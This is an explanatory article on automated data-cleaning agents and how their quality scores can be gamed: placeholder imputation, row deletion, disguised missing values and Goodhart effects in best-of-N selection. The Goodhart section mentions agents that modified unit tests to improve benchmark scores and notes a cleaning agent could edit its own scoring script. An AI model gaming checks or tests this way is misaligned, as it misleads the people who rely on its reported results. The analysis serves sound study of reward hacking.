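# When automated data cleaning games its quality score

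## What does an automated cleaning agent do, and what does it optimise?

Data cleaning is finding and correcting errors in a dataset before anyone analyses it or trains a model on it. *AlphaClean* (Krishnan and Wu, 2019) cites analysts who report spending more than 80 per cent of their analysis time on cleaning and preparation. Much research therefore aims to hand the work to a cleaning agent, a program that chooses cleaning steps to raise a number called its quality score. The agent may be a search procedure, a policy trained by trial and error, or a language model that writes and runs code. Its output is a pipeline, an ordered sequence of cleaning steps. The quality score is different from real data quality, which is how faithfully the data record what they describe and how well they serve their intended use.

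A table of five invented customer records contains most of the usual faults.

| Row | Name | Age | City | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Khan | 34 | Leeds | 31,000 |
| 2 | B. Ortiz | 52 | York | |
| 3 | C. Webb | 999 | Leeds | 27,000 |
| 4 | A. Khan | 34 | Leeds | 31,000 |
| 5 | D. Lund | 45 | York | 62,000 |

Ortiz's income is missing. A cleaner can delete the row, leave the gap, or fill it with an estimate, which is called imputation. The estimate might be the column's mean or median, or an average over the most similar rows. Row 4 repeats row 1 and is probably a duplicate record of the same person, although two people called A. Khan could share an age, a city and a salary.

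Webb's age is an outlier, a value far from the rest of its column. Nobody is 999 years old, so the value is wrong, but it isn't clear how to correct it. The number may be a code for "not recorded", or a typing error for 99 or 9. It is harder to tell whether Lund's income is wrong. A common test, the interquartile-range rule, measures the spread of the middle half of a column's values. It then flags any value that lies more than one and a half times that spread above or below the middle half. Applied to the four known incomes, the rule flags 62,000, which may be correct.

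If the agent had a correct copy of the table, it could count the cells that differ from it. Krishnan and Wu ran that experiment as a best case. In ordinary work no such copy exists, and Berti-Equille (2026), in *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models*, identifies this as the central difficulty, because cleaning, unlike supervised learning, has no correct outputs to learn from. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, explains that a suspicious value may be wrong, but it may also be unusual and correct, or follow a convention that nobody wrote down, and only an expert can settle some cases. The agent may therefore repair the value, flag it, preserve it or send it to a person.

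Fadlallah's tests suggest that even finding the errors is hard. On three datasets with planted errors, a fixed set of statistical checks reached a detection F1 of 0.561, and the best configuration built on a language model reached 0.421. (F1 combines the share of flagged values that are errors with the share of errors that are flagged; 1 is perfect.) A quality score replaces the question of whether each value is right with one that a computer can answer.

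### Four families of score

A quality score may count errors or broken rules. A rule may require that ages lie between 0 and 120, or that two rows with the same city name have the same city code. Database researchers call the city rule a functional dependency. The international standards for data quality express most of their measures as the number of items that meet a requirement divided by the number to which it applies. Jung, Restat and colleagues point out in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) that the standards often don't specify how to decide whether an item meets the requirement. Their software learns the missing details, such as the set of valid values, from a clean sample.

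Jung and colleagues then planted errors in a table of hospital data, at a 50 per cent rate in each affected column, and recorded how each measure changed. "Syntactic accuracy", here the share of values that belong to the known valid set, fell by 0.488 when they introduced typing errors. It fell by only 0.004 when they replaced values with others from the same column, because an incorrect city, for example, is still a valid city name. A measure intended for identifier columns, which is higher when more values occur only once, rose by 0.376 with typing errors because most misspellings are unique.

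**Completeness** is the share of cells that hold a value, and it can be computed from the table alone. The customer table has 20 cells and one blank, so its completeness is 0.95. Filling in Ortiz's income with any number raises it to 1. Webb's 999 also counts as a value unless someone first replaces such codes with blanks, which Jung and colleagues insist on doing. In their tests, the basic completeness measure fell by 0.493 when they removed individual cells, but did not change when they introduced typing errors, swapped values, outliers or wrong units.

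An agent may optimise **the accuracy of a downstream model**, which is a predictive model trained or run on the cleaned data, such as one that predicts which customers will repay a loan. If the model predicts better after cleaning, the cleaning presumably helped, though this depends heavily on which rows are used for the test. Strictly, held-out data are rows kept out of every cleaning and selection decision and used only for the final test, so a score that the agent receives after each attempt cannot come from held-out data.

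*Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes one such setup. A language model edits a corrupted training table in a Python session, while the model-training code stays fixed. After each submission, the agent receives the resulting model's score on clean test rows. The agents found and reduced errors in two of the three datasets. No agent recovered all the performance that full correction would have given, and they struggled with errors that span many rows, such as trends and biases.

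Developers of language models use a **learned quality classifier** to filter web text, where no simple rule defines a good document. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The developer picks a small set of trusted documents, such as Wikipedia articles or good question-and-answer pairs, and converts them and a sample of web pages into vectors (384 numbers each in the paper's experiments). A simple statistical classifier learns to tell the trusted vectors from the web vectors. It then scores every web page between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the trusted set, and the developer keeps the top-scoring fraction. The paper lists GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM among the models whose training data was filtered this way.

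*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes a variant that filters "through a proxy". A large language model grades sample documents from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a classifier learns to reproduce the grades. A trusted-set score measures resemblance to chosen examples, and an educational grade measures agreement with another model's judgement, but neither measures whether a document is true.

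Many systems mix the families. The reward in *AegisTS* (2026), a time-series cleaner, combines the drop in the rate of quality problems with how useful the data is downstream, and also accounts for how much the repairs changed the data.

### AlphaClean: searching for repairs

AlphaClean needs two things from its user: a library of cleaning tools and a quality function. The tools can be as narrow as a spell checker or as broad as a complete cleaning system. The quality function is a weighted sum of database queries, each of which returns one number about the table T:

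Q(T) = w₁q₁(T) + w₂q₂(T) + … + wₙqₙ(T)

In Krishnan and Wu's running example, one query counts violations of the rule that a city's name determines its code. A second counts city names that appear only once, since these may be misspellings. A query can also call a predictive model and return its error. The example's queries count problems, so the search aims for a low Q; reversing the sign turns Q into a quality score to raise. Krishnan and Wu weighted every query equally in their experiments. They call the function a "proxy" for accuracy, used because ground truth is not always available.

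The tools run in parallel under many settings and place their suggestions in a common pool. Each suggestion sets one cell in a row to a given value if the row meets a condition. One repair might set the code to "NYC" wherever it begins with "NY"; another might blank any population below zero. The tools may edit cells but may not add or delete rows, so they can't reduce a count of problems by deleting the rows that contain them.

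AlphaClean searches for a pipeline without using the correct values at any step. It starts with an empty pipeline and extends it with each repair in the pool to make a set of candidates. It computes Q for each candidate, drops those that score too far below the best so far, and extends the rest in the same way. There can be millions of candidates at each stage, so AlphaClean recomputes Q only for the rows that a repair has changed. It also trains a small classifier on the blocks of data it has already cleaned, to predict which repairs are worth trying on the rest.

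Krishnan and Wu tested the system on hospital records, London air-quality readings and a directory of physicians, all with known correct values. During the search, AlphaClean's solutions scored up to nine times better than those of the next best tuning method. On the physician data, the established cleaning system HoloClean reached 86 per cent accuracy alone, while AlphaClean reached 91 per cent with HoloClean among its tools and 73 per cent without it. These results show that optimising a proxy can improve data, at least when the proxy suits the errors and, as in these tests, the function also penalises larger edits.

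However, each proxy relies on an assumption about what errors look like in its dataset. The hospital function penalised cities with only one hospital, and the air-quality function gave higher scores to readings that follow a smooth curve. A small town that really has one hospital, or a real spike in pollution, therefore lowers the score just as an error would.

### Cleaning as a series of decisions

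In reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly observes a state (a description of the table), takes an action (a cleaning step), and receives a numerical reward. Over many practice runs, called episodes, it adjusts its policy (the rule that turns states into actions) to increase its total reward. The approach is attractive because a trained policy may carry over to new tables, whereas a search has to start again on each one.

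Berti-Equille (2019), in *Learn2Clean*, offered an early version with 18 methods to choose from. They covered rescaling, the selection of columns, imputation, outliers, duplicates and consistency checks. The learning rule, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of how good it is to apply method a in state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the methods a′ available in that state. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The reward depends on whether the downstream model's result improved after the step. The agent picks methods almost at random at first, then gradually favours those with the highest estimates.

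The results were uneven. On data about Google Play apps, one classifier reached an accuracy of 0.796 with Learn2Clean's pipeline and 0.734 with a human expert's. On house prices, the expert's pipeline did better at classification, with an accuracy of 0.663 against 0.518 for one of the models. For ordinary linear regression on the same houses, Berti-Equille reports a mean squared error of 2.2 × 10⁻²⁵ with Learn2Clean and 0.176 with the expert's cleaning, and counts this as a success. But an error that small means the model reproduced the prices to about twelve decimal places. A more likely explanation than good cleaning is leakage, the use of information that would not be available when the model makes a real prediction.

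The 2026 successor, L2C-TFM, prepares data for a tabular foundation model, a network that has learned from a great many synthetic tables and can make predictions on a new small table without further training. Its state consists of nine numbers. Six of them describe the data:

- the share of missing values;
- the average Wasserstein distance between each column and the same column before cleaning, that is, the least average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other;
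- the average skewness, or lopsidedness, of the columns;
- their average kurtosis, which reflects the weight of extreme values;
- the size of the smallest class relative to the largest;
- row retention, the share of the original rows that remain.

The other three are flags that record whether the agent has already imputed values, treated outliers or rescaled columns.

In the basic version, the agent has seven actions in three families: three ways to impute missing values, two to treat outliers and two to rescale. Each episode starts from a fresh copy of the dirty table and lasts six steps. At each step, the program computes the nine numbers, the policy picks an action, the action changes the table, and the reward formula scores the result. If the agent picks from a family it has already used, it receives a penalty and the table does not change, so at most three steps can change the table.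 The learning algorithm updates the policy after each episode. On eight of the ten training datasets, the reward levelled off within 2,000 to 3,000 steps.

None of the nine numbers measures whether a value is correct. Replacing Ortiz's true income with a wrong but ordinary figure would leave the state almost the same. Only the reward can push the agent towards correct values, and three of the seven reward formulas that Berti-Equille compared for L2C-TFM favoured trivial pipelines.

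A language model can take the place of the trained policy. The opening prompt in *LLM-AutoDP* (2026) instructs the agent to reach a specified accuracy by arranging four "teams", for cleaning, generating, optimising and selecting data, and forbids it to look at the data. Such an agent has little besides the score to guide it. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, concludes that current cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against invented repairs and against errors that accumulate from step to step. Safeguards are also lacking beyond cleaning. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) examined 45 systems and found that over 90 per cent had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms.

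### Why the order of steps matters

Applying the same tools in a different order can produce different data. Suppose a cleaner removes duplicates from the customer table, then blanks any income that the interquartile-range rule flags, then fills gaps with the mean. Once the second Khan is gone, the three remaining incomes are so spread out that the rule no longer flags Lund's. Lund keeps 62,000 and Ortiz receives 40,000. Now suppose the cleaner blanks outliers first, then fills gaps, then removes duplicates. The rule blanks Lund's income, and Lund and Ortiz both receive 29,667.

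The order of steps also matters for rescaling. Removing outliers first changes the minimum and maximum on which rescaling depends, as *DiffPrep* (2023) notes. If Webb's 999 is still in the age column, rescaling from 0 to 1 turns Lund's 45 into 0.01, but if the 999 is removed first, the result is 0.61. According to *DiffPrep*, data scientists usually fall back on a default order from experience. *Machine Learning for Missing Value Imputation* (2024) says that outliers must be handled before imputation, but reports a debate over whether to impute before or after standardising.

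The number of possible cleaning sequences also grows quickly as actions are added. L2C-TFM's seven basic actions, with at most one from each family, allow 112 pipelines: one empty, 7 with one step, 32 with two and 72 with three. With 17 actions, there are as many as 834. Nobody will check each result by eye, which is another reason to rely on a score.

A search that judges one step at a time can also go wrong when repairs must happen in a particular order. Krishnan and Wu built a table of 10,000 rows with errors in 5 per cent of them, and in half of the faulty rows they merged two text columns into one cell. An agent has to split such a cell before it can repair the rule violations. AlphaClean managed this when it had both splitting and spelling tools, though it took longer than with either kind alone. Its quality function counted empty cells, so splitting a cell improved the score even before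 any spelling repair. Krishnan and Wu concede that the search could go wrong if every row needed splitting before any spelling repair had an effect.

### Goodhart's law and gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal.

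In data cleaning, gaming means raising the quality score in ways that do not improve the data's real quality. The word does not imply intent. A completeness search enters 0 as Ortiz's income only because doing so raises the score from 0.95 to 1. A degenerate pipeline is a trivial one that earns close to the maximum score in this way, for example by filling every gap with a constant or changing nothing.

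## Which quality scores can rise while the data get no better?

Completeness is the easiest quality score to game. Any entry in an empty cell raises it, and so does deleting every row that has an empty cell. One remedy is to charge the agent for the rows it deletes. For L2C-TFM, Berti-Equille adapted a reward of this kind from Learn2Clean and labelled it R1:

R1 = (1 − missing cells / total cells) × √(row retention)

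With the square root, an agent that deletes 20 per cent of the rows loses about 11 per cent of its score, so it can still remove a moderate number of outliers without a large penalty.

### A worked example

Suppose a table has 100 rows and 5 columns, and 30 of the rows each lack one value, so 30 of the 500 cells are empty.

| What the agent does | Completeness | Row retention | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
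| Nothing | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Deletes the 30 rows | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Fills the gaps with careful estimates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fills the gaps with −999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When completeness is the only measure, deleting incomplete rows scores the same as careful imputation. R1 scores deletion below both careful imputation and doing nothing. But filling the empty cells with −999 still scores the same as filling them with careful estimates, because R1 reaches its maximum whenever no cell is empty and no row has been deleted, regardless of what the agent wrote in the cells.

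R1 is 1.00 whether the gaps are filled with −999, the column's average or an estimate from similar rows, but the resulting data can be very different. If six of the gaps are in an age column whose 94 known values average 40, filling them with −999 lowers the column's average to −22. Filling them with 40 leaves the average unchanged, but it probably gives most of those six people the wrong age and makes the ages look less varied than they are. An estimate from similar rows may be closer to the true ages.

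R1's protection against deletion also depends on where the gaps fall. If the same 30 rows each lacked three of their five values, doing nothing would score 0.82 and deleting the rows would score 0.84. An agent that could not fill the gaps would then score higher by deleting 30 per cent of the table, including 60 values that nobody had questioned.

### The L2C-TFM reward comparison

Berti-Equille compared R1 with several other rewards on ten public classification datasets with 155 to 48,842 rows. Three already had missing values, and Berti-Equille removed 15 per cent of the values at random from the other seven. Berti-Equille then ran all 112 possible pipelines on every dataset and found the one that scored highest on each reward. Because the search was exhaustive, any difference between the winners came from the rewards, not from a learning algorithm missing a better pipeline. For each winner,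 Berti-Equille also recorded the accuracy of TabPFN v2, the tabular foundation model for which L2C-TFM prepares data.

The rewards R2 to R5 all use the accuracy of a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The formulas for R2, R3 and R5 are:

R2 = A

R3 = 0.50 A + 0.30 r + 0.20 Q − 0.10 W

R5 = 5 × (R3 after the step − R3 before it), limited to the range −1 to 1

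A is the accuracy of a forest of 50 trees. For R2, the program splits the cleaned table into three parts, trains on two, tests on the third, and repeats this until it has tested on each part. The letter r stands for row retention. Q is the share of cells that hold a value times the share of rows that are not duplicates. W is the average Wasserstein distance between the cleaned columns and the original ones, so R3 falls a little when cleaning shifts the data. Of the three remaining rewards, R4 and R6 penalise such shifts more heavily, and R7, Berti-Equille's own proposal, resembles R3 but uses TabPFN v2 instead of the forest.

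Berti-Equille defines three ways in which a reward can fail. A reward *collapses* if the same degenerate pipeline, such as one that deletes all rows or applies no steps, maximises it on every dataset. A reward is *trivial* if a fixed pipeline maximises it while ignoring the data, for instance by filling every cell. A *reward–quality disconnect* occurs when the reward is close to its maximum but downstream results do not improve to match. Those results are accuracy, macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes with equal weight) and calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right).

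R1 scored 1.000 on all ten datasets, while TabPFN v2's accuracy on the winning pipelines ranged from 0.30 to 0.92. Berti-Equille's explanation is that any imputation maximises the formula. The action list supports this, since 15 of the 112 pipelines impute missing values and have no outlier step, so they keep every row and all score exactly 1. Their methods include filling gaps with the column mean, filling them with the median and estimating values from similar rows, with or without rescaling. Because these pipelines tie, R1 can't be used to choose between them.

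R1's tied scores are stronger evidence against it than the spread in accuracy. Accuracy would vary between datasets even if R1 had picked the best pipeline every time, because some datasets are harder to predict than others. But a score that is the same for 15 different treatments of the data can't help choose between them, and a score of 1.000 on every dataset can't show which ones still have problems.

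The experiment may also have made R1 look better than it would in ordinary use. All three imputation actions produce plausible values, and none can fill every gap with −999 or 0. A language model that writes its own cleaning code could do this.

### What the combined reward gets right

Berti-Equille found that only the R2 and R3 scores truly separated good pipelines from poor ones. Using R3 led to the choice of nearest-neighbour imputation, which fills a gap from the most similar rows, on nine of the ten datasets. Berti-Equille reports that this choice did well on accuracy, retention and quality at once.

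The 100-row table shows why R3 is harder to game. Before the small penalty for drift, filling the gaps scores the full 0.50 available for retention and quality, while deleting the 30 rows scores 0.41. Deletion could score higher overall only if it raised the forest's accuracy by more than 18 percentage points. Filling with −999 also gets the full 0.50, but R3 penalizes it for moving the columns far from their original distribution. Careful estimates usually move them much less.

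Still, choosing the same method nine times out of ten is close to the fixed choice that Berti-Equille calls trivial. Unlike R1's, R3's high scores went with high accuracy in this comparison. But the practical benefit was small. On held-out data, the pipelines that R3 selected averaged an accuracy of 0.843, compared with 0.841 with no cleaning.

Berti-Equille's published averages for R2 and R3, 0.72 and 0.98, are also hard to reconcile. By the formula, R3 cannot exceed 0.50 plus half the forest's accuracy, so if the best accuracy averages 0.72, R3 can average at most 0.86. Perhaps the program measured the forest's accuracy differently for R3, for example on rows used to train it, in which case part of R3's high score comes from an easier test.

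R3 can even fall when the data improve. Suppose a tenth of the rows in an otherwise complete table are accidental duplicates. Removing them raises Q by 0.1, which adds 0.02 to R3, but lowers retention by 0.1, which subtracts 0.03. Unless the accuracy term makes up the difference, the agent scores higher by leaving the duplicates in place. R1 has the same fault and falls from 1.00 to 0.95. The comparison could not reveal this problem because the seven basic actions do not include removing duplicates.

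R5 was meant to reward each improvement, so that an agent could not collect a high reward for one good step and then stop improving the data. Its scores were about ten times smaller than those of the other rewards. In the 100-row table, for example, filling every gap raises Q from 0.94 to 1.00, which adds 0.012 to R3, and R5 multiplies that by five to give 0.06. Added up over a whole pipeline, R5 equals five times the total rise in R3, provided that no step reaches the limit of −1 or 1, so it should still rank finished pipelines in the same order as R3. But a gain of a few hundredths gives a learning algorithm little signal to learn from.

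### Which three of the seven collapsed?

Berti-Equille concludes that three of the seven rewards collapsed: R1 and two versions of R6 (R6a and R6b), whose highest-scoring pipeline was to do nothing. This count treats R6a and R6b as separate rewards, which gives a total of seven if R7 is excluded. Berti-Equille presents R7 as a response to the comparison's findings.

The label fits R1 only loosely, because its winning pipelines filled gaps with means, medians or neighbours' values, which can be sensible repairs. R1 is trivial by Berti-Equille's own definitions, which give filling every cell as the example of that term. The problem is that the reward would have scored a bad repair just as highly.

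None of the three failures involved deleting rows, although the introduction to the same paper includes a warning about this. In Berti-Equille's example, a pipeline removes every row with a gap, reaches perfect completeness on the rest, and may then score well on accuracy because only the easy examples remain. This strategy had little chance to appear in the comparison, because none of the seven actions deletes incomplete rows, a pipeline can lose rows only through its outlier step, and R1 and R3 penalize lost rows. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would delete rows if it could do so freely and the score did not discourage it.

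Deletion did occur in a separate experiment, in which Berti-Equille trained policies on one dataset for use on others. On the two smallest datasets, hepatitis (155 rows) and heart-statlog (270 rows), the policy network began to output undefined numbers. Berti-Equille attributes this to the outlier step, which could remove every row of such a small table. TabPFN v2 cannot make predictions from an empty table, so the reward became, in effect, plus or minus infinity. The penalty for repeating a kind of action made this rarer but did not prevent it.

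Berti-Equille added two guards: the program limits each reward to the range −1 to 1, and it stops the outlier step before fewer than 10 rows remain. The failure was a breakdown in the arithmetic and does not show that the agent had found that deleting rows raised its reward. The ten-row minimum prevents the breakdown but would still let an agent delete 145 of the 155 hepatitis records, which only the retention term in the reward discourages.

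### Placeholder values that pass as data

A range check would catch −999 in an age column, but it would not catch every placeholder. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) lists 35 types of error, including the disguised missing value, where the true value is missing and the entry in its place lies within the column's allowed range. In the paper's example, an employee had not supplied a tax number when hired, and the record contains 12 345 678 901, which has the right format and satisfies the database's rule that the field must not be empty.

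Adding a range rule to a completeness score does not stop a cleaning program from raising the score with made-up values. The rule rejects −999 as an age, but the program can still fill missing ages with 0, 40 or any other permitted value and get the full score.

Disguised missing values are common even in data that no cleaning agent has touched. Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues (*FAHES*, 2018) checked 100 randomly chosen tables by hand, from sources that included American and British government data, and found them in more than half. Some were crude, such as −1 for a reference number. Others were legitimate values that could pass every integrity check, such as 1 January 2001 as the date of a medical event.

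Placeholders for missing values can go unnoticed for years. A widely used diabetes dataset on 768 women of Pima heritage records a blood pressure of 0 for some of them, which is impossible in a living patient. According to *A Framework to Detect Disguised Missing Data*, the file's documentation states that no values are missing, and *Cleaning Disguised Missing Data* (Hua and Pei, 2007) notes that many machine-learning studies had assumed the same. *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that 4.56 per cent of the blood pressures, 29.56 per cent of the skin-thickness measurements and 48.7 per cent of the insulin readings are missing. Yet *A Copula Based Supervised Filter for Feature Selection in Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025) still says its copy has no missing values, though it notes that several medical columns may contain zeros.

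Those three shares amount to 636 of the 6,144 cells in the file's eight predictor columns. The file as released has a completeness score of 1.00. Replacing those zeros with blanks is the correct first step in cleaning it, but this lowers the score to about 0.90, and careful imputation afterwards only restores it to 1.00. An agent rewarded for completeness therefore gains nothing from the work. The dataset is also one of the ten in Berti-Equille's comparison, which lists it as having real missing values. R1 could register them only if someone had already converted the zeros to blanks.

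Software can find some placeholders. The FAHES program looks for entries with an unusual format, numbers far from the rest of their column, and ordinary values that occur suspiciously often and at random. Hua and Pei's method looks for the last kind, which is harder to find. Suppose an online form offers "male" as the default answer and many customers skip the question. The rows marked "male" then include both actual men and customers who skipped. If people skip at random, those who skipped resemble the whole customer base in every other column. The method therefore searches for values whose rows contain a large subset that looks like a fair sample of the entire table, and passes them to an expert as suspected placeholders.

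Detecting placeholders that stand in for missing values works only when a few of them occur often. Hua and Pei concede that missing values replaced by independent random ones are very hard to detect, and Bhadauria and colleagues say that detection may be impossible when a placeholder is rare and fits the column's distribution. A cleaning agent could easily produce such values by filling each gap with a random draw from the same column. The completeness score would be perfect, and the table would hold few traces of the replacement.

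### When people fill the fields

Organisations also enter placeholders when a blank field causes more trouble than a false entry. American schools provide a well-documented example. Every two years the US Department of Education collects figures on how often schools physically restrain pupils or confine them alone. A district should enter zero only if no incidents occurred. If it lacks the figures, it should leave the fields blank, explain why, and submit a plan for reporting them next time.

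*K-12 Education* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 70 per cent of the country's more than 17,000 school districts had reported zero incidents of either kind for the 2015–16 school year. These included ten of the 30 districts with over 100,000 pupils. Only one of the ten, Hawaii, had confirmed that its zeros were real. The other nine had incidents that they did not or could not report, or were not collecting the data at all. Districts that left the fields blank had to submit a plan. According to GAO, two of the nine, Northside in Texas and Wake County in North Carolina, avoided this requirement because they had entered zeros instead.

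Entering a zero could avoid the extra work that a blank meant, which is the same incentive a completeness score gives a cleaning agent. The audit does not show that anyone set out to cheat, however. The instructions on zeros and blanks were hard to find, and errors in the reporting system contributed to some of the other cases.

The department's check for this flagged zeros only from districts with more than 100,000 pupils. It lowered the threshold to 50,000 for the next collection. GAO calculated that the change would have added only 65 districts in 2015–16, and that about 80 per cent of pupils attended districts too small for the rule to cover. The department later asked 4,817 districts that had reported zeros for 2017–18 to correct their figures if necessary. By December 2019, 925 of them had amended their data, according to GAO.

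In England, the health service's data body scored care providers on how complete their data were, and any financial incentives also focused on completeness. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2023) learned this from interviews with about twenty people who worked with three sets of health records. Checking whether a patient's recorded ethnicity was accurate would have meant asking the patient. The evidence of harm is weaker in this case.

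*Ethnicity coding in English health service datasets* (Scobie, Spencer and Raleigh, 2021) uses a completeness measure that counts "not stated" as a valid entry, because the rules permit that code for patients who decline to answer. By this measure, about 96 per cent of hospital inpatient records were complete in 2019–20, but only 87 per cent named an ethnic group. The share marked "not stated" had risen from 6.1 per cent in 2010–11 to 8.5 per cent. The figures do not show that staff chose the code to improve a score, and the Office for National Statistics only infers that the focus on completeness may have reduced accuracy.

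US law requires lenders to ask most mortgage applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex. In *Bank of America, N.A.* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that between 2016 and late 2020 at least hundreds of the bank's loan officers had not asked, and had falsely entered the code for applicants who choose not to answer. The bureau fined the bank $12 million and ordered it to record and audit telephone applications, which lets a reviewer compare each entry with what the applicant said.

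## Why can harder optimisation turn a useful score into a harmful one?

Filling gaps with −999 does not improve the data, even in the first cell. With other scores, a little optimisation improves the data, but further optimisation undoes the gain. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal, and they do not all cause the same damage.

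### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A regressional effect comes from noise. If a score equals quality plus error, a search for the highest score favours lucky pipelines as well as good ones. Suppose an agent tests ten imputation methods on a small sample of rows. The winning method was probably helped by the choice of rows, so its score overstates how well it will do on the rest of the table.

Extremal effects appear when a search goes beyond the range in which someone checked the score. A developer might try pipelines that remove up to 2 per cent of the values in an income column, and find that tables with fewer flagged outliers contain fewer errors. The search then picks a pipeline that removes 20 per cent. The typing errors were gone well before that point, so the extra deletions remove the real incomes of well-paid people.

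In both cases the agent only chooses among options. A causal effect arises when the agent changes something and the change breaks the link between the score and what made it informative. In hospital records, completeness may go with accuracy because careful clerks produce both, but a program that fills in the blanks raises completeness without making the clerks more careful. The crudest version is filling gaps with −999. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing pupils' grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

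Adversarial effects need a second party with its own goals. For example, a web publisher who learns that a filter favours pages resembling Wikipedia can write advertisements in an encyclopaedic style. A search procedure has no goals, so it can't be an adversary in this sense, but it's less clear whether a language model can. *Scaling Laws* judged the models in its 2022 experiments too weak to manipulate a score strategically, and warned that later ones might do so. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites recent reports of agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results. A cleaning agent that can edit its own scoring script has the same opportunity.

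### Picking the luckiest pipeline

A short calculation shows how much harm the regressional effect can do. Suppose each pipeline's score is its quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are both normally distributed (on a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the two vary equally, quality accounts on average for half of any given score. The table shows what to expect when an agent tries several pipelines and keeps the highest-scoring one. The basic version of L2C-TFM has 112 pipelines, so the table includes that number.

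| Pipelines tried | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 112 | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gap between score and quality widens from 1.09 with ten pipelines to 2.29 with 1,000. Quality still rises, though by shrinking amounts, so this effect alone does not explain why data get worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates a classical bound: the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution is at most √(2 ln N). In this example, even a million pipelines could not raise the winner's expected quality above 3.72.

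Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. They prove that when quality and error are both normally distributed, quality keeps rising with the score even if quality and error are correlated, provided that quality varies more than error. But the score becomes worse at distinguishing between the top pipelines. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 across all pipelines in the example, but only about 1.41/m among those that score above a high threshold m. When an agent spends hours choosing between its last few finalists by score, its choice depends mostly on error.

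According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the regressional effect seems the easiest to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Here, that means halving every score, which removes the expected overestimate of the winner's quality, but the same pipeline still ranks first. Discounting changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others.

### Noise that does cause a decline

Bad pipelines often have noisier scores. Suppose one pipeline leaves 1,000 test rows and gives a model with a true accuracy of 0.80, while another deletes all but 20 test rows and gives a model with a true accuracy of 0.75. The second has about a 23 per cent chance of scoring 0.85 or more by luck, compared with less than one in 10,000 for the first. If the search includes many pipelines like the second, it will probably select one of them.

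Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that noise of this kind can make a search do worse than random choice. They study best-of-N selection, which draws N candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. In one simulation where the noise was largest on the poorest candidates, the score had a rank accuracy of 0.828, yet the quality of the selected candidate fell as N grew. A score can therefore rank most pairs of candidates correctly but be wrong about the few with the highest scores, and a large search selects only from those few.

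The shape of the noise matters even when every candidate is equally noisy. Under normal noise, an error of 5 is so much rarer than an error of 4 that a very high score still indicates a good candidate. Gui and colleagues show that quality then rises towards its maximum as optimisation gets harder. Under Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often, quality levels off. If the noise is heavy-tailed, an error of 101 is almost as likely as an error of 100, so an extreme score carries almost no information about quality. Any early gain then disappears, and the selected candidate ends up no better than a random pick.

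El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already explained Goodhart's law in this way, by the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that error and quality are independent, and construct a case in which large errors coincide with low quality. In that case, optimising the score drives quality to its minimum.

A formula from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, indicates when the decline begins. They divide candidates into correct and incorrect ones, each with normally distributed scores. If the correct ones have the higher mean but the incorrect ones have the larger spread, selection first helps and then harms. The incorrect candidates catch up at roughly

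n* = exp[ (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ]

With a difference in means of 1.5 and a difference in spread of 0.5, n* is about 90, so a search through 112 pipelines would have passed it. Halving the difference in spread raises n* to about 66 million. Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough scale rather than the exact best stopping point. Because n* is so sensitive to the difference in spread, it is hard to use unless someone knows both spreads well.

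Researchers disagree about how simple the pattern is. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as N grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If so, an agent could safely stop at the first decline, provided quality rose at first. But if quality falls first and then recovers, an agent that stopped at the first decline would miss the recovery. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result, that true quality changes direction as N grows no more often than average quality does as the score rises.

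An example supports the weaker claim. Suppose candidates are good if they score in the upper half, except that those in the top 1 per cent are bad and those in the top 0.001 per cent are good again. The chance that the highest-scoring candidate drawn is good is 0.49 with one draw, 0.90 with ten, 0.01 with 1,000 and almost 1 with a million.

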